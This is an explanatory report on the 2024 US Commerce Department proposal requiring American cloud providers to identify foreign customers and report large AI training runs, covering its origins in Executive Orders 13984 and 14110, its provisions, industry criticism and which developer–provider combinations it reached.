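# Why US cloud customer-identification rules cover foreign customers of American clouds but not American developers using foreign ones

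## Cloud computing, customer identification and the orders behind the proposals

Customer-identification rules for cloud computing require companies that rent out computing power to find out who is renting it. The United States has proposed such rules but has none in force. The proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report to the government when one trains a large AI model on rented machines. It came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers US export controls.

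The 2024 cloud proposal would not have covered an American AI developer renting a cluster in Norway from a Norwegian company, because the customer is not foreign and the provider is not American. Changing only one of those facts would not normally have brought the deal under the proposal. This section gives background on why BIS chose these limits, covering how developers get computing power, where the idea of identifying customers came from, and what two presidents asked the Commerce Department to do.

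### How a developer obtains computing power

Training a large model means running thousands of specialised chips together over a fast internal network for weeks or months. A developer can buy the chips and install them in its own building or leased space. It then has no cloud provider, and the outsiders who know about the cluster are mostly the chip seller, the power company and perhaps a landlord.

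A developer more often rents computing power than buys it. The legal term for the relevant kind of rental is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), where the customer rents processing, storage or networking and runs its own choice of software. Under the proposed definition, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), the customer typically controls the operating system, storage and applications but not most of the hardware. The definition covers virtual servers, where several customers share one physical machine, and "bare-metal" servers, where one customer has the whole machine. It does not cover software as a service, where the customer uses a finished program over the internet.

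The third route is through a reseller, a company that buys capacity wholesale from a cloud provider and rents it to others. The provider's customer is then the reseller, and the provider may not know who the developer is.

The division of control settles most of what a provider can see. It knows the account name, the means of payment, the network addresses that log in and the number of machine-hours, since it bills for them. From the machine-hours it can work out a ceiling on the size of a training run. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). The most they could perform is

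10^4 × 10^15 × 7.8 × 10^6 = 7.8 × 10^25 operations,

and the real total will be well below that, because chips seldom run at peak speed. The provider does not ordinarily see what the operations were for. The same 90 days could go into one large model, a few hundred small experiments, or answering users' questions with a model that already exists. The code, the training data and the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) all sit inside software that the customer controls. With virtual servers the provider runs the layer that divides up the machine and could in principle look inside. With bare metal it lacks even that. A managed service, in which the provider also configures and maintains some of the software, gives it a better view.

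Cloud providers may know less about their customers' identities than one would expect. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, when Commerce asked in 2021 what cloud companies collected before opening an account, commenters replied that there was no uniform set of data, but that providers usually required an email address and a payment method. Anyone with a card can open that kind of account online. A lease of 10,000 chips is a negotiated contract, probably worth tens of millions of dollars, and the provider will certainly know the name on it. It is harder for the provider to learn who owns the company it is dealing with or, if that company is a reseller, who will use the machines.

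### Know your customer: from banks to clouds

The duty to ask such questions comes from banking. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made American banks keep records and report large cash transactions. After the attacks of September 2001, section 326 of the USA PATRIOT Act required the Treasury to set minimum standards for identifying anyone who opens an account. Rules issued in 2003 require each bank to have a written customer identification program (CIP). Before opening an account, the bank must collect the customer's name, address, identification number and, for an individual, date of birth. It then checks these details against documents or other sources and keeps the records. In 2016 the Treasury added a duty to identify the people who control a corporate customer or own at least 25 percent of it.

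The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) borrowed heavily from the customer-identification rules for banks. In its summary of the cloud proposal, it cited the "know your customer" (KYC) duties already in place in other industries as protection against fraud, theft and the financing of terrorism. A commentary in the National Law Review likened the proposed cloud programs to the information banks keep. Like a bank, a cloud provider would have had to form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer", and the proposal used the same 25 percent cut-off for owners.

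The cloud proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was narrower than the bank rules it borrowed from. A bank must identify both American and foreign customers, collecting a taxpayer number from US citizens and usually a passport number from foreigners. A cloud provider would have had to ask each customer enough to learn whether it and its owners were American, and would have had no further duties for those that were. The presidential order on which the proposal rested is a better explanation for this difference than industry opposition. By BIS's own account, commenters in 2021 generally supported verifying all prospective customers, although most also worried about the cost and some thought that capable hackers would get past any check.

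### Provider, developer, hardware

A government that wants to know about large training runs can place the duty on any of three things.

A customer-identification rule can bind the company that rents out the machines, as bank rules bind the bank. It then reaches all of that company's customers, but not the customers of companies outside the rule. Washington can regulate an American cloud company more readily than a Norwegian one.

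A person-based rule can bind the developer in whatever country it rents computing power, much as US sanctions law binds American citizens and companies wherever they do business. It also gets its information from the developer, which knows what it trained and on how many chips. But the government has to rely on the developer's own account unless somebody else can check it.

The US can also attach conditions to the chips. Most advanced AI chips are designed in the US or made with American technology, and US export law can still apply to them after they are sold. The clearest current case is the BIS rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", in force since 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than a set amount of remote computing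 power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries. Exporters are therefore expected to obtain records of the data centre's customer checks, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Norwegian data centre may end up screening its customers because of the chips it uses, but that screening is meant to identify Chinese and similar ownership, not American customers training very large models.

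### Executive Order 13984

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It generally affects companies only once an agency has turned it into a regulation, usually by publishing a proposal, taking comments and issuing a final rule.

Donald Trump signed Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (White House, 2021), on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. It addresses hacking, not AI training. The order describes foreign attackers who rent American servers, use them to steal data or probe critical infrastructure, and move to new servers before investigators can catch up. Foreign resellers of American capacity made this easier. Trump wanted American providers to verify their customers' identities and keep records that investigators could later demand.

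The order's opening findings are broader than its instructions. In the findings, Trump wrote that providers must verify "the identity of persons obtaining" an account, with no mention of nationality. In section 1, which instructs the Commerce Department, the duty is to verify "a foreign person". The order's legal basis also concerns foreign threats. Trump invoked the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a statute for dealing with threats from abroad, and built on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks that Barack Obama had declared in 2015. Section 2 let the Secretary of Commerce restrict or forbid accounts for particular foreign persons, or for customers from particular countries, with a record of abuse.

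Joe Biden left the order in place. Commerce had 180 days, until July 2021, to propose regulations, but missed that deadline by two and a half years. It first asked for comments in September 2021, in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Department of Commerce, 2021), and received 21. According to the blog Chemical Facility Security News, BIS sent a draft proposal for White House review on 16 August 2023 and received approval on 19 January 2024.

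Biden signed his own order on AI on 30 October 2023, in the middle of that review. The government's regulatory agenda for autumn 2023, which the blog quotes, still described the draft as carrying out only Order 13984. So the AI provisions seem to have been added to a cybersecurity regulation that was already written, or nearly so, to cover foreign customers of American clouds.

### Executive Order 14110 and its two tracks

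Biden's Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI, dealt with large training runs in two places, under two different statutes.

Section 4.2(a) covered domestic reporting. In it, Biden used the Defense Production Act (DPA), which lets the government demand information from American industry, to direct Commerce to collect self-reports from companies developing the most capable models and from anyone who acquired or held a very large computing cluster.

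Sections 4.2(c) and 4.2(d) covered foreign customers and relied on IEEPA. Under 4.2(c), an American cloud provider would have to tell Commerce whenever a foreign person transacted with it to train a large model that could be useful for cyberattacks. The report would include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Foreign resellers of American cloud capacity would have to give the provider the same information, and the provider would have to cut off any reseller that refused. Under 4.2(d), providers would have to make sure that these resellers verified their own foreign customers. BIS put both provisions into its 2024 cloud proposal and dealt with section 4.2(a) in a separate September proposal on reporting by developers.

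The American exclusion looks much less odd when the two tracks are read together. The Biden administration did not need cloud providers to tell it about OpenAI or Google, because those companies were to report directly. It might have no practical power over a foreign developer, so it made sense to ask the American company renting out the machines. Developers would also have given better information, since they know their own training runs in detail, while a cloud provider often knows little more than the machine-hours used. BIS therefore proposed that providers report only transactions of which they had "knowledge".

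Under this design, the American developer in Norway belonged on the domestic track. The cloud rules would not cover it, for both of the reasons given at the start, but the developer would itself have to report. This exclusion was tolerable as long as both the cloud rules and the domestic reporting duty existed.

### Where the orders and the proposal stand

Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the presidential instruction behind both tracks. Order 13984, which he had issued earlier, remained in force. On 24 March 2026 he extended the cyber emergency for another year. The White House notice, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), lists Order 13984 among the steps taken under the emergency and marks Order 14110 as revoked.

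The fate of the cloud proposal is less clear. Comments closed on 29 April 2024. The law firm Akin reported in *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* that some commenters warned the rule would drive well-intentioned AI developers to non-US providers, but the firm still expected BIS to go ahead. That still looked likely at the end of 2024. The Commerce Department's autumn agenda listed both the cloud proposal and the developer-reporting proposal at the final-rule stage, according to the trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily in *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024).

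By the next agenda the cloud proposal had gone from the newsletter's lists of proposed and final rules, as Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) shows. Oddly, the developer-reporting proposal was still there, although Trump had by then revoked the order that called for it. (An entry called "Cloud Computing Products and Services" also appears, but that is a different project, about cloud services supplied by companies tied to foreign adversaries.)

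A rule that leaves an agency's active lists has not necessarily been abandoned, because agencies keep separate lists of long-term actions and withdrawals. *Exports Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a 2025 digest by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, does not include the cloud proposal among the withdrawals it highlights. The firm's 2026 digest, *Tariffs Trade Remedies Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, does not mention the proposal under any heading, including those for long-term and withdrawn rules. Both digests are selective, so these omissions prove little. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 fiscal year highlights three BIS projects, which concern AI chip exports, copper tariffs and drones.

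As of December 2026, the proposal is probably dormant, since there is no sign of a final rule or a formal withdrawal. Proposed rules do not expire by themselves, so BIS could in principle resume work on this one. But it could hardly finalize it as written, because the training-run reports, and much of what the proposal asked of foreign resellers, came from Biden's revoked order.

The customer-identification part still rests on Order 13984. In its *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, advised BIS to proceed for the time being with customer identification alone. Such a rule would let the government see which foreigners rent American servers, but it would not require reports of training runs. Order 13984 does not instruct BIS to ask about American customers, whether they rent servers in the United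 States or abroad.

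## What the 2024 cloud proposal required of American providers and their foreign resellers

Under the rule as BIS drafted it, an American cloud provider could rent chips to a small AI company in São Paulo, but it would first have to establish who the company and its owners are. It might later have to tell the Commerce Department what the company is training.

### Opening the account

The provider first determines whether a customer is American or foreign, because the rule stops applying to an account once the provider finds that the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. Both founders are beneficial owners because each holds more than 25 percent. The investor is a beneficial owner only if she has "substantial control" over the company, a phrase that BIS asked the public to help define.

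The proposed text, which AGORA reproduces, sets a minimum list of what the provider must collect from a foreign customer and its foreign owners:

- the legal name, and for a company every name under which it does business
- a street address, and the places from which the customer will use the service
- for a company, the country under whose law it exists and the names of its beneficial owners
- the means and source of payment, down to the card number or the address of a cryptocurrency wallet
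- an email address and a telephone number
- the internet addresses from which the customer logs in, with the date and time of each login

The provider must have every item on the list before it opens the account, but the last item cannot exist until someone has logged in. BIS presumably wanted providers to keep a running log, since the same clause mentions "ongoing verification".

The proposal did not require providers to collect customers' passport or tax numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that checking national identification numbers would burden providers too much and was unnecessary for establishing identity. In this respect, the identity check would have been less strict than a bank's.

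The provider then has to verify what the company told it. It can use documents, other methods, or both, as long as the choice suits its size, its services and the risks its customers pose. If the check fails or raises doubts about the company, the provider must look further into the people behind the account, including its signatories.

If a founder's papers do not match the name on the payment account, the provider turns to its written program. The program must set out when to refuse or close an account and how a legitimate customer who fails the check can get redress. It must also set the terms on which a customer may use an account while the check is still running, for example with restricted permissions. That last provision is hard to reconcile with the requirement to verify customers before opening an account. BIS seems to have been undecided, because it asked commenters whether to allow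 any access before verification.

The provider must keep the customer's identifying information, a copy or description of each document, the methods it used and their results, and a record of how it resolved any discrepancy. It must keep these records for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it. BIS chose two years so that investigators could still get the records if they later suspected an account.

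Each provider would send Commerce a yearly certification describing its customer-identification program and its foreign business. The certification would state how many accounts belong to foreign customers the provider could not verify, and when it will close each of those accounts if the customer remains unverified. The provider would hand over customers' names and payment details only if law enforcement asked for them or the customer trained a reportable model.

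### Buying through a foreign reseller

The São Paulo company might instead rent from a Lisbon firm that buys capacity wholesale from the American provider. The proposed text is worded as if it bound the Lisbon firm too, since foreign resellers "must obtain" the same minimum information from their own foreign customers. But BIS relied on the American provider to ensure that its reseller did this, and made the provider responsible for the reseller.

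Under sections 7.303 and 7.304, the provider must ensure that every foreign reseller has a written identification program that meets the same standards as its own. It must notify Commerce before it supplies a new foreign reseller. Each year it collects from its resellers the same information it reports about itself and files a certification for each. If Commerce asks to see a reseller's program, the provider has ten calendar days to produce it.

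The provider must take steps to close a reseller's account when it receives evidence that the reseller has no working customer-identification program or is making no good-faith effort to keep malicious users out. It must end the relationship within 30 calendar days if it knows that the reseller has not fixed the faults, or if continuing "otherwise increases the risk" of malicious use, a phrase that could be read to cover almost any reseller. BIS described a stricter duty in its preamble (the explanation published with the rule), where evidence of a failure is enough to require termination within 30 days. The preamble does not mention a chance to fix the problem.

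The proposal leaves unclear who would hold the records of a reseller's customers. The reseller's program must cover record-keeping, but the sentence that sets the two-year minimum names only US providers. The gap bears on the rule's purpose, because one of BIS's complaints was that investigators could not get identifying information from foreign resellers. If a reseller in Lisbon kept the files, an American investigator would still need its cooperation, or pressure from its supplier, to see them.

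The proposal was simpler for American resellers. BIS treated them as providers in their own right, and they could adopt their supplier's program by agreement.

### A way out for careful providers, and a ban for some customers

Under section 7.306, a provider can set up an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program instead of identifying its customers. The provider lists warning signs, such as suspicious identity papers or unusual account activity, watches for them, and responds by monitoring the account, suspending it or calling the police. Its board or a senior manager has to approve the program, and the provider has to keep the list up to date.

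The provider then applies to the Secretary of Commerce, who consults the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence. Voluntary cooperation with law enforcement and membership of a consortium that shares threat data count in the provider's favour. A successful applicant no longer needs an identification program, but it must report on its deterrence program every year, and the Secretary can revoke the exemption at any time. Each foreign reseller needs a separate finding.

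An exempt provider would still have had to report training runs, so it would have needed to know which of its large customers were foreign and to have their names, addresses and payment details ready to report. The exemption would therefore have been less useful than it first appears to companies that rent out big AI clusters.

Section 7.307 contains the two "special measures" of Order 13984, which let the Secretary forbid or restrict accounts for particular foreign persons or whole countries. A country qualifies if a significant number of people there offer or obtain American cloud services for malicious purposes. The São Paulo company could lose its account because of what other people in Brazil did.

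Before acting against a country, the Secretary must consider the extent to which attacks come from it and whether it has a legal assistance treaty with the United States. When choosing a measure, the Secretary also considers what it would cost American providers and legitimate business. A measure lapses after 365 days unless the Secretary publishes an extension.

BIS contradicted itself about when a measure would take effect. Under section 7.307, a measure would apply "as soon as" the Secretary issued the determination, though providers would not have to act on it for 180 days. According to the preamble, it would take effect 30 days after publication.

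Training a large model is not a ground for either measure. The proposal would have let Commerce learn of a foreign company's training run and recommend precautions to the provider. Commerce could also have reviewed the deal under its existing powers over technology transactions. But section 7.308, which deals with training, does not ban training itself.

### Reporting a training run

Once the São Paulo company has its account, it leases a large number of chips. Whether the provider must report the lease depends on what kind of model the company is training and on what the provider knows.

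A transaction with or on behalf of a foreign person would be reportable if it led or could lead to the training of a large AI model with abilities useful in cyberattacks. BIS's proposed definition of such a model lists possible uses from finding software vulnerabilities to spreading disinformation. On its own, this definition would cover most large language models.

A model would count if it met technical conditions that Commerce would later publish as interpretive rules. BIS said that one condition might be the computing power used for pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. BIS does not appear to have issued these rules, and it had little reason to without a final regulation to interpret.

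Biden's Order 14110 contained an interim test, which BIS left out of the proposed text. Until Commerce set its own conditions, the order covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations on a fast-networked cluster in a single data centre able to perform 10^20 operations a second. The lease in the earlier example, 10,000 chips for 90 days, falls below both figures, because it provides at most 7.8 × 10^25 operations in total and 10^19 a second. A 90-day lease of 100,000 of the same chips could meet both.

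The provider must report when it has "knowledge" of such a transaction. BIS took the term from export-control law, where it covers both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is so or will be so. The government can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or deliberate avoidance of them. A provider has knowledge if the customer has disclosed its plans, and probably also if the provider sees all the signs and deliberately avoids asking.

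The provider has 15 calendar days to file a report after the transaction, or after learning of it. "Transaction" includes proposed deals, so a report could be due before training begins, and the form therefore asks for the expected start date. A foreign reseller has the same 15 days to report to its American supplier, which must forward the report within 30 days of the transaction. Read literally, that 30-day limit does not work for late discoveries. If a reseller learned on day 40 what its customer was training, it would still have 15 days to report, but its supplier's deadline would have passed ten days earlier. A provider also has 15 days to answer follow-up questions from BIS and 15 days to correct a mistake it discovers.

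Each report repeats the customer's identifying details and adds facts about the run:

- the estimated number of operations
- the start and finish dates
- the customer's training practices, including the main type of AI chip
- how the customer protects the trained model's weights
- any security breach in the previous four years that exposed weights or source code

BIS estimated that a report would take 20 minutes on average, which seems low for a form that includes four years of another company's security incidents.

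In the first of BIS's four examples, a foreign company signs an agreement with an American provider to train a model that meets the technical conditions, and the deal is reportable. In the second, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for its own computing service. The American company has to report if it has reason to believe that the foreign company will spend those credits on a reportable model.

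In the third example, an American company agrees to train a model for a foreign client. The model as planned does not meet the reporting conditions, but the deal becomes reportable partway through, when changes to the training or new findings about the model's abilities give the company reason to believe that it will. In the fourth, an American company trains a reportable model for a foreign client on machines in a third company's building. The American company must report, but BIS placed no duty on the building's owner. BIS did not say which country the building is in.

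The third and fourth examples extend the rule beyond companies that rent out machines. The duty in section 7.308 falls on US cloud providers, but the American company in these examples trains the model itself, as a service, and BIS calls it only "a U.S. person". An American consultancy that trained a model for a Brazilian client on another company's cloud might reasonably wonder whether it was a "provider".

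In three of the examples, the American company knows about the training because it has agreed to host it or is doing the work itself. In the investment example, BIS assumed that the company had reason to believe the training would happen. BIS gave no example of the harder and perhaps more common case, in which a customer rents thousands of chips and does not say why. It did ask commenters what warning signs, if any, should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a reportable model.

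### Penalties and BIS's estimate of the cost

Failing to run an identification program, file a certification or report a training run would have been a violation punishable under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). A civil fine can reach $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A wilful violation carries a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected unintentional failures to lead to civil penalties. It would have given companies about a year after a final rule to comply.

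BIS could only roughly estimate how many companies its proposal would cover. It identified a core group of about 25 providers operating in the United States. For an upper limit, it added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers in the Census Bureau's figures, though it conceded that most of them probably do not resell cloud services. Mainly because of the uncertainty about resellers, its estimate of the total annual cost ranged from $270,672 to $171.7 million.

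The estimated cost of checking a customer drew the most criticism. BIS assumed that each check would take a manager about 20 minutes and cost $39, and that each provider would open between 100 and 1,000 covered accounts a year. Even in the high estimate, checking customers ($71.5 million) would cost slightly less than updating the written programs ($72.8 million).

BIS put the government's cost of reviewing notifications at $409,200, but the inputs it listed (500 notifications, two officials, ten hours each, $102.30 an hour) multiply to $1,023,000.

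### Whether the burden was worth it

Akin counted 522 submissions in response to the proposal. The industry objected loudly to the cost, but its figures are not much more reliable than BIS's own.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents mostly small and medium-sized hosting companies, data centres and domain registries, compared the $39 with a 2022 survey in which banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 and 31 to 210 days on each customer review. A review that takes at least a month is very unlikely to be the check a bank makes on somebody opening a current account. The survey is a better guide to the cost of investigating a corporate client that wants to lease a cluster, and few customers do.

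The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) used a different method to estimate a compliance cost of $2.5 billion a year. American banks spent about 5.2 percent of their revenue on "know your customer" compliance in 2019, and SIIA applied that percentage to the American cloud industry's revenue of $48.6 billion. This assumes that cloud companies would have to do as much as banks, which watch for suspicious payments and report them to the government. The cloud proposal imposed no such general duty.

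BIS probably underestimated the cost of its proposal. It noted that four large companies dominate the market, and each surely opens more than the 1,000 foreign accounts a year in BIS's estimate. In the preamble, BIS also expected providers to collect data from existing customers, but it left those customers out of its cost tables. And as the Internet Infrastructure Coalition pointed out, a provider cannot identify its foreign customers without asking everybody. BIS more or less accepted this, saying in the preamble that customer identification programs would include the minimum data collection for all prospective customers, although providers would not have to verify the Americans among them.

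To accommodate small firms, BIS proposed to let providers scale their programs to their business, to let resellers use a supplier's program, and to offer the exemption. It declined to exclude small providers altogether because attackers could then use them to reach everyone else.

A more serious objection was that the checks would miss the people they were meant to catch. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from a Washington technology think tank, says such people could evade the checks with stolen payment details, shell companies, or verified accounts bought on the black market. Much of the industry relied on NSTAC's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure* (2023), a report by a committee that advises the president on telecommunications security. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition quoted the committee's finding that identity checks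 on foreign customers would be unlikely to reduce abuse and might cause friction with allies.

The trade group CCIA (2024) wanted deterrence programs to be the main method rather than an exemption, and SIIA agreed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) went further and asked the government to revise or rescind Order 13984. *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products*, by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, discusses the idea of a consortium to run deterrence programs.

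The finding of the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC) should be taken seriously for hackers who rent a cheap server for a week and abandon it. But the White House had asked the committee in December 2022 to study what internet companies could do voluntarily, and it finished a month before Biden's AI order added training runs to the problem. A stolen credit card would not be enough to lease 10,000 chips, though a well-funded front company might be able to lease them.

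In CSET's comment, Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024) accepted that identifying customers would not stop every malicious user, but supported the checks as a first step that might deter some and help providers identify others.

### Whether a provider can detect a training run

SIIA told BIS that a provider normally sees only how much computing capacity a customer uses and on what type of machine, but the reports required details of training and security that customers regard as highly confidential. SIIA argued that because the rule covered any transaction that "could result" in a large model, a provider would have to question almost everyone who bought capacity. It also wanted BIS to exclude fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), which the definition of "training" seemed to include.

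The proposal required a report only when a provider had "knowledge" of a reportable training run, so a provider that did not know what its customer was doing, and had not avoided finding out, had nothing to report. But the yearly certification had to describe the tools a provider used to detect such runs, which implies that it should have some. Once a report was due, the provider also had to describe training and security practices that only the customer knew about. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition proposed letting providers rely on the customer's own certification about its model. That would have been workable, but providers would have had to take the customer's word.

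SIIA also argued that a regulation could not override the Stored Communications Act, a statute that generally forbids cloud companies to give the government a customer's name, address or payment details without legal process such as a subpoena. BIS's preamble discussed European and Californian privacy law but not this Act. BIS never published a final rule, so it never had to respond.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also objected to the later interpretive rules. An agency can issue an interpretation without asking for public comment, but it normally has to take comments before it creates a new legal duty. BIS planned to publish the technical conditions without taking public comments, but it also called them "binding". The objection looks strong because those conditions would determine who had to report.

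Critics and more sympathetic commenters were fairly close on how to define a reportable model. SIIA asked for narrow technical criteria that a provider can observe. Feldgoise and Dohmen recommended a threshold of computing power as an imperfect but probably the best option, and suggested that providers could screen for customers who exceed it. Computing power was the only thing both sides agreed a provider can measure. If BIS set the threshold too low, it would receive more reports than it could review, and if it set the threshold too high, it would miss smaller models with worrying abilities.

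Feldgoise and Dohmen doubted that BIS had explained why it wanted the training reports. They pointed out that an attacker does not need to train a model, since criminals had already used Meta's freely available Llama 2. They advised BIS to delay the reporting requirement until allied governments adopted matching rules, because foreign developers could otherwise avoid it by using a non-American provider. A developer could also avoid reporting by splitting the work among several American providers, so that none of them handled enough computing to pass the threshold.

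## Who is covered in each combination of developer, provider and place

Whether the 2024 cloud proposal applied to a cluster lease depended mostly on the nationalities of the cloud company and the developer renting from it, and little on where the machines were. An American cloud company had the same duties at a data centre in Norway as at one in Virginia, and the proposal did not cover an American developer renting at either one.

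### The definitions

BIS took the central definitions from Order 13984, in which Trump had already settled who and what counted as American:

- A US person is a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident, an entity organised under US law (including its foreign branches), or "any person located in the United States".
- A US IaaS product is an IaaS product that a US person owns, or that operates on US territory.
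- A US IaaS provider is a US person that offers any IaaS product.

Anyone who is not a US person is a foreign person. A person can be a US person by nationality or by location, so the term covers both an American citizen who lives in São Paulo and a Brazilian engineer who lives in Boston. A company is a US person if it is organised under US law, even if its whole staff works in Singapore.

The definitions of product and provider are easy to confuse. A product can count as American because of where it operates, but a provider must be a US person. *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, applied the product definition to providers, telling companies that an organisation would count as US-based if a US person owned it or if it operated in the United States. Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers* kept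 closer to the proposed text and described the rule as applying to US persons that offer IaaS products and to their foreign resellers.

A Norwegian company with an American owner would be a covered provider under Crowell & Moring's description, but not under the proposed text, because it is a foreign entity. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in the preamble that a US provider's foreign subsidiary is not itself a US IaaS provider.

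A Lisbon firm that buys American capacity and lets its customers install their own software on it is clearly a foreign reseller. Its status is less clear if it uses the capacity to run its own application. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked BIS to confirm that a firm doing this would not be a reseller, and complained that the proposal did not show how to distinguish resale from other services. If the firm is not a reseller, it is an ordinary foreign customer, and the American provider would have to identify the firm but not the people using its application.

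It is also unclear whether training platforms, where the developer supplies data and the provider's software handles most of the training, count as IaaS. BSA (2024), a trade association for the software industry, thought the IaaS definition excluded "platform as a service" products, because their software is predefined, and asked BIS to write the exclusion into the rule. On that reading, a foreign developer could train a model on an American company's platform without the company having to identify it as an IaaS customer. This is hard to reconcile with BIS's own example of an American company that trains a model for a foreign client, which BIS treated as reportable. There is no such doubt about whether the service is IaaS when a developer leases bare chips and installs its own software.

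### How the US-person exclusion works

Section 7.302(d) states the US-person exclusion twice, in slightly different words. Under paragraph (d)(1)(i), the proposal does not apply to an account if the provider "determines" that the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. Under paragraph (d)(2)(iv), if the provider "verifies" this, the account is exempt from "any other regulation in this subpart". The subpart is the whole cloud proposal, so the account is also exempt from training reports, even though the clause is in the section on identification.

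Section 7.308, on training reports, covers only transactions "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person". Even if BIS had deleted the exclusion from section 7.302, providers would not have had to report an American developer training a model for itself.

The difference between "determines" and "verifies" matters to providers. Under the preamble, they would not have to verify Americans, but the proposed text, which AGORA reproduces, requires "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claims to be a US person. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition complained that BIS did not explain what evidence would be enough, or how a provider could identify an American company's beneficial owners without demanding non-public ownership records. It also asked whether a provider could rely on the customer's answers.

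BSA expected providers to search for ownership information on every customer, including companies listed on a stock exchange. That is probably right for a cautious provider, though a listed company often has no individual shareholder with 25 percent. An American developer would therefore have had to show who owned it before a provider could treat it as outside the rule. This would be a small amount of work for a company negotiating a lease of 10,000 chips.

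BIS says in the preamble that the exclusion would end, and the duty to verify would return, if the customer added a foreign beneficial owner or resold some or all of the account to a foreign person. A summary on Mondaq (2024) repeats both conditions. Under the proposed text, providers must require customers to tell them about new owners, but there is no similar requirement for resale. However, an American developer that sublets its spare chips is offering IaaS, which would make it a US IaaS provider with duties towards its own customers.

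BIS asked commenters whether to require providers to securely delete the data they had collected on accounts that only US persons opened, owned and could access.

### One American developer, three leases

A hypothetical Delaware company has offices in California and two American founders, each holding more than 25 percent. It wants to train a model large enough to meet any test BIS might have set.

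The developer first rents a cluster in Virginia from an American cloud company. That company is a US IaaS provider, and the cluster is a US IaaS product both because a US person owns it and because it operates on US territory. The provider must therefore have an identification program and use it to find out whether the developer is American. Once it establishes that the developer and both founders are US persons, it has no further duties towards that account, and it does not report the training run. BIS probably could not have demanded much more. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition questioned whether IEEPA allows the government to regulate transactions entirely among US persons, such as this lease.

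The developer then rents a similar cluster at the same cloud company's site in Norway. The cluster is now outside the United States, but a US person still owns it, so it remains a US IaaS product. The provider has the same duties as in Virginia, as long as the American company itself supplies the service and not a Norwegian subsidiary. *The long arm of US AI regulation reaches through the cloud*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, said that training by non-US customers on an American provider's platform would be covered even if it took place outside the United States. As before, the Delaware company is not covered.

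Finally, the developer rents a cluster in Norway from a Norwegian company that owns the machines. The company is not a US person, so it is not a US IaaS provider and has no duties under either section. The cluster is not a US IaaS product either. Even if the company did have duties, they would end once it learned that its customer and the founders were American.

The developer doesn't have to report anything in any of these places. Its provider has to identify the developer in Virginia, but nobody has to in the Norwegian company's data centre.

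### Every combination

The table applies the same reasoning to all twelve combinations. It assumes that a developer's beneficial owners have the same status as the developer, that a foreign developer has no presence in the United States, and that each developer trains a reportable model on its own behalf. A "Yes" under training reports also assumes the provider or reseller knows about the run. A "No" under identification can still mean someone has to check whether the developer is American.

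| Developer | Provider | Data centre | Customer identification | Training report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | US cloud | US | No, after a status check: § 7.302(d)(1)(i), (d)(2)(iv) | No: § 7.302(d), § 7.308(b) |
| US | US cloud | Abroad | No, after a status check: § 7.302(d)(1)(i), (d)(2)(iv) | No: § 7.302(d), § 7.308(b) |
| US | Foreign reseller of a US cloud | US | No, after the reseller's status check: § 7.302(d), § 7.303(b) | No: § 7.302(d), § 7.308(b) |
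| US | Foreign reseller of a US cloud | Abroad | No, after the reseller's status check: § 7.302(d), § 7.303(b) | No: § 7.302(d), § 7.308(b) |
| US | Non-US provider | US | No: § 7.302(d), even if the provider counts as a US person | No: § 7.308(b) |
| US | Non-US provider | Abroad | No, for two reasons: provider, § 7.302(a); customer, § 7.302(d) | No, for two reasons: provider, § 7.308(a); customer, § 7.308(b) |
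| Foreign | US cloud | US | Yes: § 7.302(a), (d) | Yes: § 7.308(a)(1), (b) |
| Foreign | US cloud | Abroad | Yes, if a US person owns the product: § 7.301, § 7.302(a), (d) | Yes: § 7.308(a)(1), (b) |
| Foreign | Foreign reseller of a US cloud | US | Yes, by the reseller: § 7.302(c), § 7.303(b) | Yes, through the US cloud: § 7.308(a)(2), (b) |
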